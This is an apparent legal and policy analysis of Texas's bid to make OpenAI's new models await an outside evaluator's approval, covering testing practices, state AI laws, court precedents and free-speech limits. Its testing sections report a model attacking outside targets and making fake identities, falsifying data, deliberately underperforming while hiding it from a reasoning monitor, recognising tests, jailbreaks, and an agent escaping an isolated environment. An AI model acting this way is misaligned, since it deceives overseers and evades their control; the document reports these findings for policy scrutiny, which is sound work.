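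When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a group that has represented bereaved families, called for independent testing. *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) quotes her as saying that companies that police themselves can never be held to their word.

A tester can be a separate organisation and still depend on the company whose models it tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had four private organisations attack its safeguards, and it describes its relationships with them as longstanding. Experienced testers know where to look for weaknesses, but a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason not to delay the client's product. A judge could have OpenAI pay the evaluator through the court and bar the evaluator from other work for the company. Few organisations can test such models, and many of them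 already work with AI companies, so this restriction would leave even fewer candidates. The evaluator would also need to be independent of Texas, which is a party to the case.

An evaluator could review only the guardrails trained into the model, or the whole system, including the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds for users. OpenAI runs many of its own tests on the model alone. Such tests would show how the model responds to a suicidal teenager but not whether an alert reaches a parent, and Common Sense Media found that the alerts failed. A review of the whole system would be more useful to Texas, but it would take longer and go out of date whenever OpenAI changed an account setting.

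The request also doesn't limit the guardrails to the harms in the petition. If they cover help with biological weapons and hacking as well as self-harm, no single evaluator is likely to have all the necessary expertise.

### From review to approval

Texas wants approval, which means that a new model stays out of Texas until the evaluator agrees to its release. Approval differs from review, auditing, certification and disclosure. A reviewer tests a product and reports the results, which the company may ignore. An auditor checks whether a company followed certain rules, often its own. A certifier compares the product with a written standard. Disclosure needs no outsider, since the company publishes its own results.

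The evaluator would need a standard for approving new models. Applied literally, the natural rule that a new model must be no worse than the one it replaces would have blocked OpenAI's update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports the share of replies in deliberately difficult conversations that did not break the company's rules. With the update, that share rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and fell from 0.933 to 0.925 on extremism. People worried about vulnerable users would accept that small drop in exchange for the gain on mental health.

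A new model would often break such a rule by chance alone. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally safe models in 13 categories, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each. If the errors are independent, the evaluator will wrongly find a decline in at least one category about half the time.

The choice of baseline also matters. According to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.1*, the later GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5 but better than the August version. An evaluator could approve or refuse it depending on which version Texans were using, and they would still be using the August version if the October update were awaiting approval.

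The alternatives are a fixed minimum score and an overall judgment of risks and benefits. A fixed score is easy to apply, but the DTPA offers no more basis for one than for a maximum failure rate. An overall judgment is more sensible, but it would give a private evaluator wide discretion over which models Texans may use.

### How outside testing works now

Outside organisations already test OpenAI's models before release, but OpenAI decides what access they get and whether to release a model. For GPT-6 Astra, an internal safety group made a recommendation and the company's leadership then decided.

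The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack targets outside simulated hacking exercises when internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some runs it created fake identities to get malicious code accepted by an open-source software project. Nothing real was at risk, and Astra sometimes noticed that the setting was simulated, so it might behave differently outside a test. OpenAI published these findings and released the model. An evaluator with the power to approve models would have had to decide whether attacks in 2 of 500 runs were too many.

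Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. For two of those days it had high-volume access to a near-final version whose reasoning it could read. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite the drop, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

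SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received several versions of Astra, including one without the usual refusals. It found that Astra's safeguards blocked 82.9% of the biological requests they should have blocked and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

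The four private organisations looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own team, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking. The company says it addressed them. The two efforts may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that an independent evaluator needs an insider's access to do the job well.

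The American counterpart of UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI got early access in 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and found new vulnerabilities. CAISI used the early access to learn how the system worked, and attacked the product after its release. Neither institute licenses models, and UK AISI has said since its founding that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

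These outside tests of Astra covered hacking, biology, deception and monitoring. OpenAI itself ran the tests of self-harm, violence and teenagers' safety. An evaluator for Texas would therefore have to do new work on the harms that led to the lawsuit.

### What OpenAI's own tests measure

The October 2025 scores come from conversations based on difficult cases in real use, and OpenAI had other language models grade the replies. The score for replies to users who expressed an intention to harm themselves rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and the score for sexual content involving minors rose from 0.906 to 0.959. On these hard cases, the updated model still broke the rules about 7% of the time in the first category and 4% in the second.

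To test whether Astra would help with violence, OpenAI had automated attackers write prompts meant to trick it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned the attacks in training. Astra refused 94.7% of prompts in the moderate category and 98.3% in the severe category. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 21.6% and 48.3%, but the comparison favors Astra because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

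GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that OpenAI released 19 days after Astra, refused 77.0% of the moderate prompts. About one attack in four succeeded against Luna, compared with one in 19 against Astra, so an evaluator would need to approve each GPT-6 model separately.

OpenAI tests safety for teenagers in six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, with its protections for minors switched on. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. Luna did better than its predecessor in five and worse on self-harm, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance. A good score would not show that OpenAI can tell which users are teenagers.

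OpenAI tests its models in simulated conversations about mental health, in which an artificial user adapts to what the model says. The score is the share of the model's messages that follow the rules, which can make a model look safer than it is. If each message independently has a 99% chance of following the rules, a conversation with 50 model messages has only about a 61% chance of containing no violations. An evaluator for Texas should probably measure the share of conversations without violations instead.

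### What testing can miss

Even a very long test covers only a few hours of simulated conversation, while some of the people in the lawsuits used ChatGPT for months. A chatbot with memory can gradually accumulate information about a user and begin to respond as if a delusion were true, and a tester with eight weeks can't observe six months of that process. OpenAI partly addresses this by starting some tests in the middle of long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. It also measures behaviour after release, and approval before release can't replace those measurements.

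Models increasingly recognise tests. Astra mentioned a possible evaluation in 50.6% of samples when Apollo ran it at its highest reasoning setting. A model may behave better when it recognises a possible test than it does with real users. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but the best source of realistic conversations is OpenAI's records of what people type, and giving an outside reviewer access to those records raises privacy problems.

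The written reasoning that testers read for signs of bad intent is also becoming less informative. OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. UK AISI found that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

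These last results matter more for hacking than for the harms Texas describes. A chatbot can give a teenager harmful advice without any hidden plan, and a tester can see that advice. The length and variety of real conversations are a more serious obstacle to testing for risks related to self-harm and eating disorders.

Testers also make ordinary mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly.

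### What other laws and proposals require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model (one of the most powerful models), they must also publish a report that covers any role outside evaluators played. A developer that used none can say so and still release the model.

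New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that version left the developer to assess the risk. The final law is closer to California's.

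Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits begin in 2028. Because they are not tied to model releases, a developer could release several models between audits.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proposed stronger rules for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's plan comes closest to what Texas wants, because someone outside the company could stop the company from proceeding. But under his plan the government would have to step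 in to block training, whereas the order Texas seeks would bar OpenAI from releasing a model until the evaluator acted.

None of the four makes release depend on an outside evaluator's approval, and neither does Texas's own AI statute. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes that statute as prohibiting, among other things, systems that intentionally aim to encourage self-harm or crime. Texas is therefore asking a judge for a stricter rule than any of these legislatures has adopted. Its request also covers more kinds of harm than the California law, which mainly covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

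### How delays would build up

If OpenAI finished a new model every six weeks and a single evaluator took eight weeks to review each one, one at a time, a backlog would build up. Eight weeks is not excessive, since Common Sense Media spent five on its first round of tests of ChatGPT alone.

| Model | Ready in week | Review starts in week | Reaches Texans in week | Delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
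| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 18 | 24 | 32 | 14 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 16 |
| 6 | 30 | 40 | 48 | 18 |

The evaluator takes two weeks longer to review a model than OpenAI takes to release the next one, so the delay in Texas grows by two weeks with each model. By the time Texans get the sixth model, OpenAI has released the ninth in the rest of the country.

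Two evaluators working in parallel would prevent the queue and keep every model's delay to eight weeks. With only one evaluator, OpenAI could submit just its newest model each time the evaluator became free. The delay would then vary between 8 and 12 weeks, and about one model in four would never reach Texans. Letting OpenAI release a model after a deadline unless the evaluator objected would also limit the delay, but it would be a weaker requirement than approval.

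OpenAI sometimes releases models faster than the example assumes. It released Astra on 3 September 2026 and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September. With one evaluator and eight-week reviews, Texans would have received Astra on 29 October. If the evaluator had then reviewed the other two together, Texans would have received them on 24 December, 13 weeks late.

### Whether approval would protect Texans

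The best argument for independent approval is that OpenAI profits from a release and also decides whether the model is safe enough. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in the trial liked the update. An outsider with no stake in the launch might have taken the testers' doubts more seriously. Mondaq's *AI Reporter February 2026* (2026) summarises a private lawsuit alleging that OpenAI rushed the original GPT-4o to market despite knowing that some features could endanger vulnerable people. No court had accepted that allegation at the time.

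The power to refuse approval would also help with the weaknesses in current testing. Apollo could not make OpenAI wait for a fourth day of testing. An evaluator whose approval OpenAI needed could insist on more time, a version of the model with readable reasoning, and working parental alerts.

Several attorneys general made a related complaint in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). During a test in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a supposedly isolated environment through a software flaw and reached the internet. According to the letter, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and had not confirmed that the environment was secure. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's judgment about its own precautions. But the approval requirement would not have prevented the incident, because it applies to release and OpenAI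 was still testing the agent internally.

The main drawback of requiring approval is that it delays safer models as well as more dangerous ones. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update and reported that the update cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. At the earlier estimate of 10,500 Texans a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent, the older model would have handled about 84,000 such cases during an eight-week review, counting each person once per week. By comparison, a review that stopped the GPT-4o update would have prevented a few days of overly flattering replies to Texans.

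That comparison is a little unfair to Texas. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update quickly because users immediately noticed the flattery and complained. A subtler fault, such as a tendency to agree with delusions after weeks of conversation, could last for months before anyone traced it to an update. Approval is more useful if such faults are common and an evaluator can find them, but short tests are most likely to miss faults of this kind.

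The evaluator's incentives would probably make the delays worse. It could be blamed for approving a model that later encouraged a suicide, but nobody would know if a model it held back would have prevented one. OpenAI could also advertise that a court's evaluator had approved a model, which might lead parents to trust the model more than the tests justified.

A judge could reduce delays by letting OpenAI release safety repairs immediately and have them reviewed afterwards. American drug rules similarly let a manufacturer strengthen a warning label before the regulator approves the change. Later review would work well for an edited system prompt or a new filter. It would be harder to apply to the October update, which changed how the model behaved in many kinds of conversation. OpenAI would also have a strong incentive to describe its next model as a repair.

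## Whether a court can create an approval requirement and give it to an evaluator

Section 17.47 of the DTPA lets a court prevent deceptive practices, but it doesn't mention approving products. Texas therefore has to argue that keeping a new model from Texans until an evaluator approves it is a way of preventing deception. The argument needs five premises:

1. A court's power to prevent future violations covers models that OpenAI has not yet released.
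2. Approval addresses the deception that Texas has proved.
3. A narrower order would not be enough.
4. A court may rely on an outside evaluator.
5. The evaluator's decisions stay under the court's control.

Texas needs all five to get the order it wants, though it could fail on one or two and still get something weaker.

### Models that do not exist yet

OpenAI can object that a model it has not finished has not deceived anyone. Every injunction governs future conduct, but a judge can usually stop an activity in advance only if it will very probably do harm. This rule appears in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the ruling on what Meta must change to protect children. Texas courts likewise refuse to forbid speculative wrongs. The failures of OpenAI's past models are weak evidence about the next one,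 since Astra resisted requests for help with violence far better than its predecessor did.

Texas can reply that the deception is in the advertising, which may change little from one model to the next. An injunction can cover the same wrong in a slightly different form, so a judge could forbid OpenAI to advertise a protection that doesn't work, whether the model is current or future. This reply is sound, but it only gives the court power over how OpenAI describes its future models, while Texas wants power over whether OpenAI releases them.

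### Why truthful advertising might not be enough

If the violation is a false claim, the obvious remedy is to replace it with a true one. Requiring approval is a poor substitute, because a company could falsely advertise a model that passed the evaluator's review or honestly advertise one that failed.

| | OpenAI describes the model honestly | OpenAI overstates its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator approves | Texans get the model and nobody is deceived | Texans get the model and the deception |
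| Evaluator refuses | Texans lose a model that deceived nobody | Texans avoid the model |

OpenAI would not violate the DTPA by releasing a model with a prominent and accurate warning that it sometimes gives dangerous advice about drugs, but the order would still keep the model out of Texas if the evaluator refused to approve it. The approval requirement also would not stop OpenAI from violating the DTPA by advertising an approved model as incapable of harming a child.

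Texas could answer that OpenAI's old claims have already persuaded parents that ChatGPT is safe, and that editing a web page won't change their minds. Courts have faced this problem before with Listerine, a mouthwash whose maker had advertised it for decades as a defence against colds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company to include a correction in roughly its next $10 million of advertising, but Listerine stayed on sale. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court upheld the correction over the company's objection because the false belief would otherwise have outlasted the advertisements.

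A better answer is that ChatGPT itself deceives people, for example by claiming to have feelings, and that testing a model before release could directly prevent this. However, the evaluator would then need to check only for such deception. Texas wants a review of the model's safety guardrails, which include protections against hacking and other misuse that may not deceive the user.

Texas could also point out that customers can't test safety claims themselves. Law360 has warned companies that calling a technology "safe" could create liability under the DTPA even if they only meant to describe their priorities. This is a good reason to have an outsider check what OpenAI advertises, and Texas has obtained something similar before.

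In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning its summaries almost never contained serious inventions. Texas thought the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Fox Rothschild's *AI companies need to be transparent Texas AG says* (2024), a law firm's client note from that month, recommends the same two options to companies that advertise AI.

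Pieces could keep selling its software without an auditor's permission. A similar order would let OpenAI release any model but forbid it to call the model safe for teenagers until an independent tester had substantiated the claim. Launching a model without saying anything about its safety would be commercially awkward, so the order would give OpenAI a reason to improve its guardrails. It would also fit a proven deception much better than the approval requirement does.

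### Whether a narrower order would do

OpenAI could point to narrower orders that no court has yet tried on it, such as orders to correct its advertising, provide working parental alerts and regularly report failure rates. A judge could also require the company to give Texas its test results two weeks before each release. If the results looked bad, the state could ask the judge to block that release.

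If OpenAI only had to give advance notice of a new model, it could release the model unless Texas persuaded a judge to stop it. An approval requirement would block the release until OpenAI persuaded the evaluator to allow it. A plaintiff normally has to prove its case before a court restrains a defendant, and an approval requirement would reverse that for every new model, including those Texas had no complaint about.

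Texas would reply that some injuries would happen before a court could hold a hearing. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after about three days, but a vulnerable person could come to harm sooner. This argument is strong where a failure could kill someone. It would be most persuasive if Texas showed that OpenAI had already broken a narrower order, or had released a model despite test results showing a specific danger. Without such evidence, a judge would have little reason to start with the most restrictive option.

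### Experts who report and experts who decide

Rule 171 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint a master, an outsider who does part of the court's work, but only "in exceptional cases, for good cause". The master works under the judge's orders and files a report, which the judge can accept, change or reject. The rule also requires the master to be a citizen of Texas, which would exclude UK AISI and probably most of the specialists who tested Astra.

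The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Simpson v. Canales* (1991), holding that a trial judge had gone too far by sending every dispute over the exchange of evidence in an injury case to a master. A case is not exceptional just because it is complicated or the judge is busy, and a judge needs the parties' consent or a statute to depart from the rule. *Simpson* counts against handing over a whole category of future decisions before anyone knows which of them will be difficult, even though Texas could fairly say that testing a frontier model is beyond any judge's expertise, not merely time-consuming.

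Texas might argue instead that the evaluator would not be a master. A judge who found a building unsafe could presumably forbid the owner to reopen it until a licensed engineer had certified the repairs, and that would not make the engineer a judge. This is probably Texas's best analogy. But the engineer's role is acceptable because the engineer inspects one known defect against a building code. The evaluator would inspect models with no known defect and would have no code to apply.

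Courts have more often used monitors, who check whether a company is obeying an order and report what they find. If the company disagrees, the judge decides. In 2013, after Apple lost a case over e-book prices, a federal judge in New York imposed a monitor on it despite its objections. The monitor could assess Apple's antitrust policies and staff training, but Apple didn't need his permission to sell anything.

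The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook is closer to what Texas wants because it covers new products. The FTC had accused Facebook of breaking an earlier privacy order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new terms for 20 years, and a federal judge approved the settlement in 2020. Facebook's own staff must review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before the company introduces it. An independent assessor, whom the FTC must approve, examines the whole privacy programme every two years but cannot block a product.

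In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta, formerly Facebook, from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme complied with the order. Meta fought the proposal in court, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it. Even under this proposal, the assessor would have judged the programme rather than each product. The FTC also made the proposal after it said Meta had broken two earlier orders, while Texas wants its evaluator in a first case.

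### Who would control the evaluator

Under the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes, the judge could hold OpenAI in contempt just for releasing a model without approval. He would not have to consider whether the model was dangerous or its advertising false.

Texas law limits when the state can give a private body that much power. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers that the Legislature had given a private foundation to charge cotton growers for pest control. The court considered, among other things, whether a public body could review the foundation's decisions, whether the foundation had a financial interest in them, and whether the Legislature had given it adequate standards. Although the case concerned a statute, a judge should have trouble giving a private body powers by injunction that the Legislature could not give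 it. A qualified evaluator's expertise would help Texas's case, but the reported request would hurt it by providing neither standards for the evaluator's decisions nor a way to review them.

A judge could fix the lack of review by making the evaluator's decision a recommendation. If OpenAI or Texas objected within, say, a week, the judge would hold a hearing and decide. That would answer the objection about delegation, but it would make a district judge a regulator of AI models. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026, and under this arrangement the judge might have had to rule on all of them.

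He would also need a standard for deciding whether the evaluator had made a mistake. *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) illustrates the problem. LabMD was a medical laboratory that had exposed the personal information of about 9,300 people through a file-sharing program. The FTC ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" data security program and have an outsider assess it every two years. LabMD had not agreed to the order, and a federal appeals court struck it down. The judges said that if the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order, each side would bring an expert to say what was reasonable, and a court could punish the company only by inventing a requirement that was not in the order.

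An order not to release a model without the evaluator's approval would partly avoid this defect, because it would be clear whether OpenAI had obeyed. But OpenAI still would not know what it had to do to get approval. The vagueness that defeated the *LabMD* order would remain, except that the evaluator would resolve it instead of a court. A written standard, such as a list of tests with a pass mark for each, would largely solve this problem.

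### What the New Mexico judge ordered and refused

New Mexico's case against Meta is the best test of these arguments, because the state asked for outside oversight and the judge had to rule on the request without Meta having agreed to it. After the jury's verdict in March 2026, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, from 4 to 22 May to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and what Meta would have to do about it.

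Meta compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air. It argued that a court could make the owner stop the emissions, but not close the factory or stop making its product. On 6 August the judge accepted the comparison but ruled against Meta, treating psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. A headline from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, compares the result to the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste.

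| Subject | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Outside child safety monitor | Refused |
| Changes to recommendation algorithms | Refused |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Left to lawmakers |
| Proof of age | Mostly what Meta had proposed |
| Time limit for minors | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Push notifications to minors | None at night or during school hours, with some exceptions |
| AI chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations with minors |
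| Compliance | Public reports by Meta every six months for five years |

The judge refused the monitor because the state had been "extremely vague" about what the monitor would check and by what standard. A factory monitor normally measures known pollutants against set limits. The state's proposed monitor, he wrote, would have been like one that chose the pollutants, set the limits and decided whether the factory should make a different product. Texas's evaluator would have much the same freedom, and could also keep OpenAI's product off the market. The judge preferred to write requirements that anyone could check and let the state return to court if Meta broke them.

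Even checkable requirements can be ambiguous. Meta must improve its rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5% over five years. If it now detects 60%, the target could be 63% or 65%, depending on whether the increase is 5% of the current rate or five percentage points.

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court gave outsiders some say in Meta's decisions. The state must approve the safety notices that Meta shows to users, and university review boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers qualify for access to its data. Before Meta changes its system for reporting child abuse, it must seek advice from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives the reports. Meta also can't weaken the required protections for minors unless the state or the court agrees. None of these terms lets an outsider stop Meta from releasing a new product. A judge could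 adapt the last one for OpenAI, so that it could release a new model to Texans without approval as long as parental alerts still worked.

The judge may still appoint a monitor or special master for a particular requirement if the parties keep returning to court over it. A Texas judge could likewise start with specific duties and add an evaluator only for a duty that OpenAI repeatedly failed to meet.

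The judge was also reluctant to make rules for an industry in a case against one company. He thought the state's age-check proposals would drive users to Meta's competitors, and he noted that Britain, the European Union and Australia had acted through legislation. On the hardest cases, users near age 13, he wrote that "the regulatory solutions to these problems lie in the executive and legislative branches". He gave similar reasons for declining to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, along with concerns about free speech and federal law. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also said after winning that the ruling should prompt lawmakers and Congress to act, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026).

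Texas can distinguish the New Mexico ruling, which does not bind a Texas judge, and could avoid much of the criticism by proposing tests and pass marks for its evaluator. But the New Mexico judge applied public nuisance law, which aims to end harm and so gives more room for changing a product than a law against deception does. He tied disclosure and education most closely to Meta's deception. Since he would not appoint a monitor even under public nuisance law, Texas will need a much more precise proposal to get an evaluator under a law against deception.

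An appeal may change or overturn the ruling. Before the ruling, Meta argued that the state wanted more than a court could order, according to MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*. The judge granted only about 15% of the money requested. Meta said it would appeal, and it has no deadline for introducing the new features, ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

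### Agreed and imposed orders

A company that settles gives up objections that could defeat the same terms in a contested case. The orders against Facebook and LabMD both required a broad compliance programme and outside assessments every two years. Facebook agreed to its order and is bound by it, while LabMD successfully challenged the order against it.

| Order | Agreed or imposed | Outsider's role |
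|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | Agreed | Assesses the privacy programme every two years |
| LabMD, struck down in 2018 | Imposed by the FTC | Would have assessed data security every two years |
| Pieces, 2024 | Agreed | Substantiates advertised figures, if Pieces chooses an audit |
| Meta in New Mexico, 2026 | Imposed by a judge, partly from Meta's proposals | No general monitor |
| Texas's request against OpenAI | Neither so far | Approves or refuses each new model |

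Texas's recent success against the chat platform Discord also involved an agreement. The state had asked for maximum safety settings by default on new accounts, among other changes, according to Crowell & Moring. Discord replied that many of the changes involved trade-offs with privacy and users' control. The state obtained a temporary injunction after two days of hearings in Collin County, where it has now sued OpenAI. *Texas Secures Discord Injunction as Child Safety Debate Grows*, from Texas Policy Research, describes the injunction as an agreement. The case shows that a lawsuit in that court can change a product quickly, but it is poor evidence of what a judge there would impose on a company that refused to agree.

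### The AI law that Texas already has

OpenAI can also object that requiring approval for a product is a job for the Legislature. The Texas Constitution is unusually explicit about separating the powers of government, and the Legislature recently decided how to regulate AI. Its Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, does not require approval.

The Act forbids AI systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids systems made to discriminate unlawfully or infringe constitutional rights, and systems made solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Other rules apply to government agencies, including a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour.

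Most of these prohibitions depend on what the developer intended. If ChatGPT encourages a teenager's suicide because OpenAI trained it badly, the company has not broken the Act. Texas would have to prove that OpenAI intended that result, which even a company that cared only about money would have little reason to want. The DTPA is much easier to use, because Texas can win an injunction against a misleading safety claim without proving that OpenAI intended harm.

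The attorney general must also give a company written notice and 60 days to correct a violation before suing under the Act. If the company fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, he can't sue. The DTPA's seven-day contact requirement doesn't let a company avoid a suit this way. The Act also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing, which OpenAI does a lot of.

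Timing may have been another reason for not using the Act. At least two of the incidents in the petition, the Texas teenager's death and the Florida State University shooting, happened in 2025, before the Act took effect. Texas gave up the chance of larger penalties. A violation that a company can't cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 under the Act, against at most $10,000 under the DTPA. Texas could still add a claim under the Act later. If it gave notice on the day it sued, the 60 days would end on 22 December 2026.

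The Act does not prevent Texas from suing for deception, because it doesn't regulate safety advertising and the DTPA's remedies add to those in other laws. Texas can also argue that the Legislature's silence about approval is not a prohibition, and that judges often order things no statute specifically mentions. For example, the New Mexico judge found no statute setting a limit of 90 hours a month.

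But the Legislature did create an advisory council on AI, and it denied the council the power to make binding rules. It also set up a programme in which approved companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain licences, and it barred the attorney general from seeking penalties under the Act over a system that nobody has deployed. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies assess the risks of AI used for important decisions, such as hiring, but legislators dropped that requirement too. It would be odd if a judge could use a 1973 consumer law to give a private evaluator more power over AI than the Legislature gave its own council.

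The requirement's duration would also matter. Press accounts mention no end date, so a permanent injunction could still require approval for models OpenAI released in 2040, long after it had corrected every advertisement in the petition. A judge could tie the requirement more closely to the deception by limiting it to models that OpenAI advertised as safe for minors and ending it after a fixed period without new violations.

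## Free speech limits on requiring approval before release

Even if an approval requirement covered only models advertised as safe for minors, it would let someone decide in advance which models may answer Texans' questions. OpenAI could challenge the requirement as a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. The company would have to show that either its models' answers or the release of a model is protected speech, that waiting for approval restrains that speech, and that no exception applies.

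### What a prior restraint is

A speaker who faces a penalty can still speak, let the public judge, and argue in court afterwards that the speech was lawful. A prior restraint keeps the public from hearing the speech, at least for a time, and often before a court has found it unlawful. The government must therefore overcome a heavy presumption that a prior restraint is unconstitutional.

Conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over false statements by its AI is an example of liability after the fact. Google lost its bid to escape the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Damages would make Google pay for what its AI had already produced, but would not require Google to get approval before releasing its next model.

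Product licences are also required before a sale, but most of them, such as approval to sell a drug, do not restrain speech. A ban on false advertising does restrain speech, but the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the US Supreme Court suggested that the traditional rule against prior restraints may not apply to advertising. Texas will want the judge to treat the approval requirement as a product licence or a remedy for false advertising, while OpenAI will compare it to film censorship.

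### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

No appeals court seems to have decided this. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free speech grounds and compared its chatbots to computer-controlled characters in video games (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025).

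Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.) The company had to show that a chatbot resembles a video game in the ways that matter to the First Amendment, not just that the two are similar.

Texas can cite this order, but it is weak authority. Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to a news report republished by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. She also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", which is hard to reconcile with doubting that the output is speech. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, notes that she let claims over defective design and missing warnings proceed without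 deciding that Character.AI is a product. Her order would not bind a Texas judge, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled in January 2026.

A Georgia state court leaned toward the opposite view in the same month, when it rejected a radio host's defamation suit over a false accusation ChatGPT made against him. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia ruling suggesting that a chatbot's output could be expressive speech. A court may rule on whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI before the Texas case reaches trial. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow has told a federal court that it does not, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

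Legal scholars disagree mainly about whose speech a chatbot's output would be. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that users have a right to read what a chatbot writes and use it to express themselves, even though the chatbot itself has no rights. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model produces text, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating anything.

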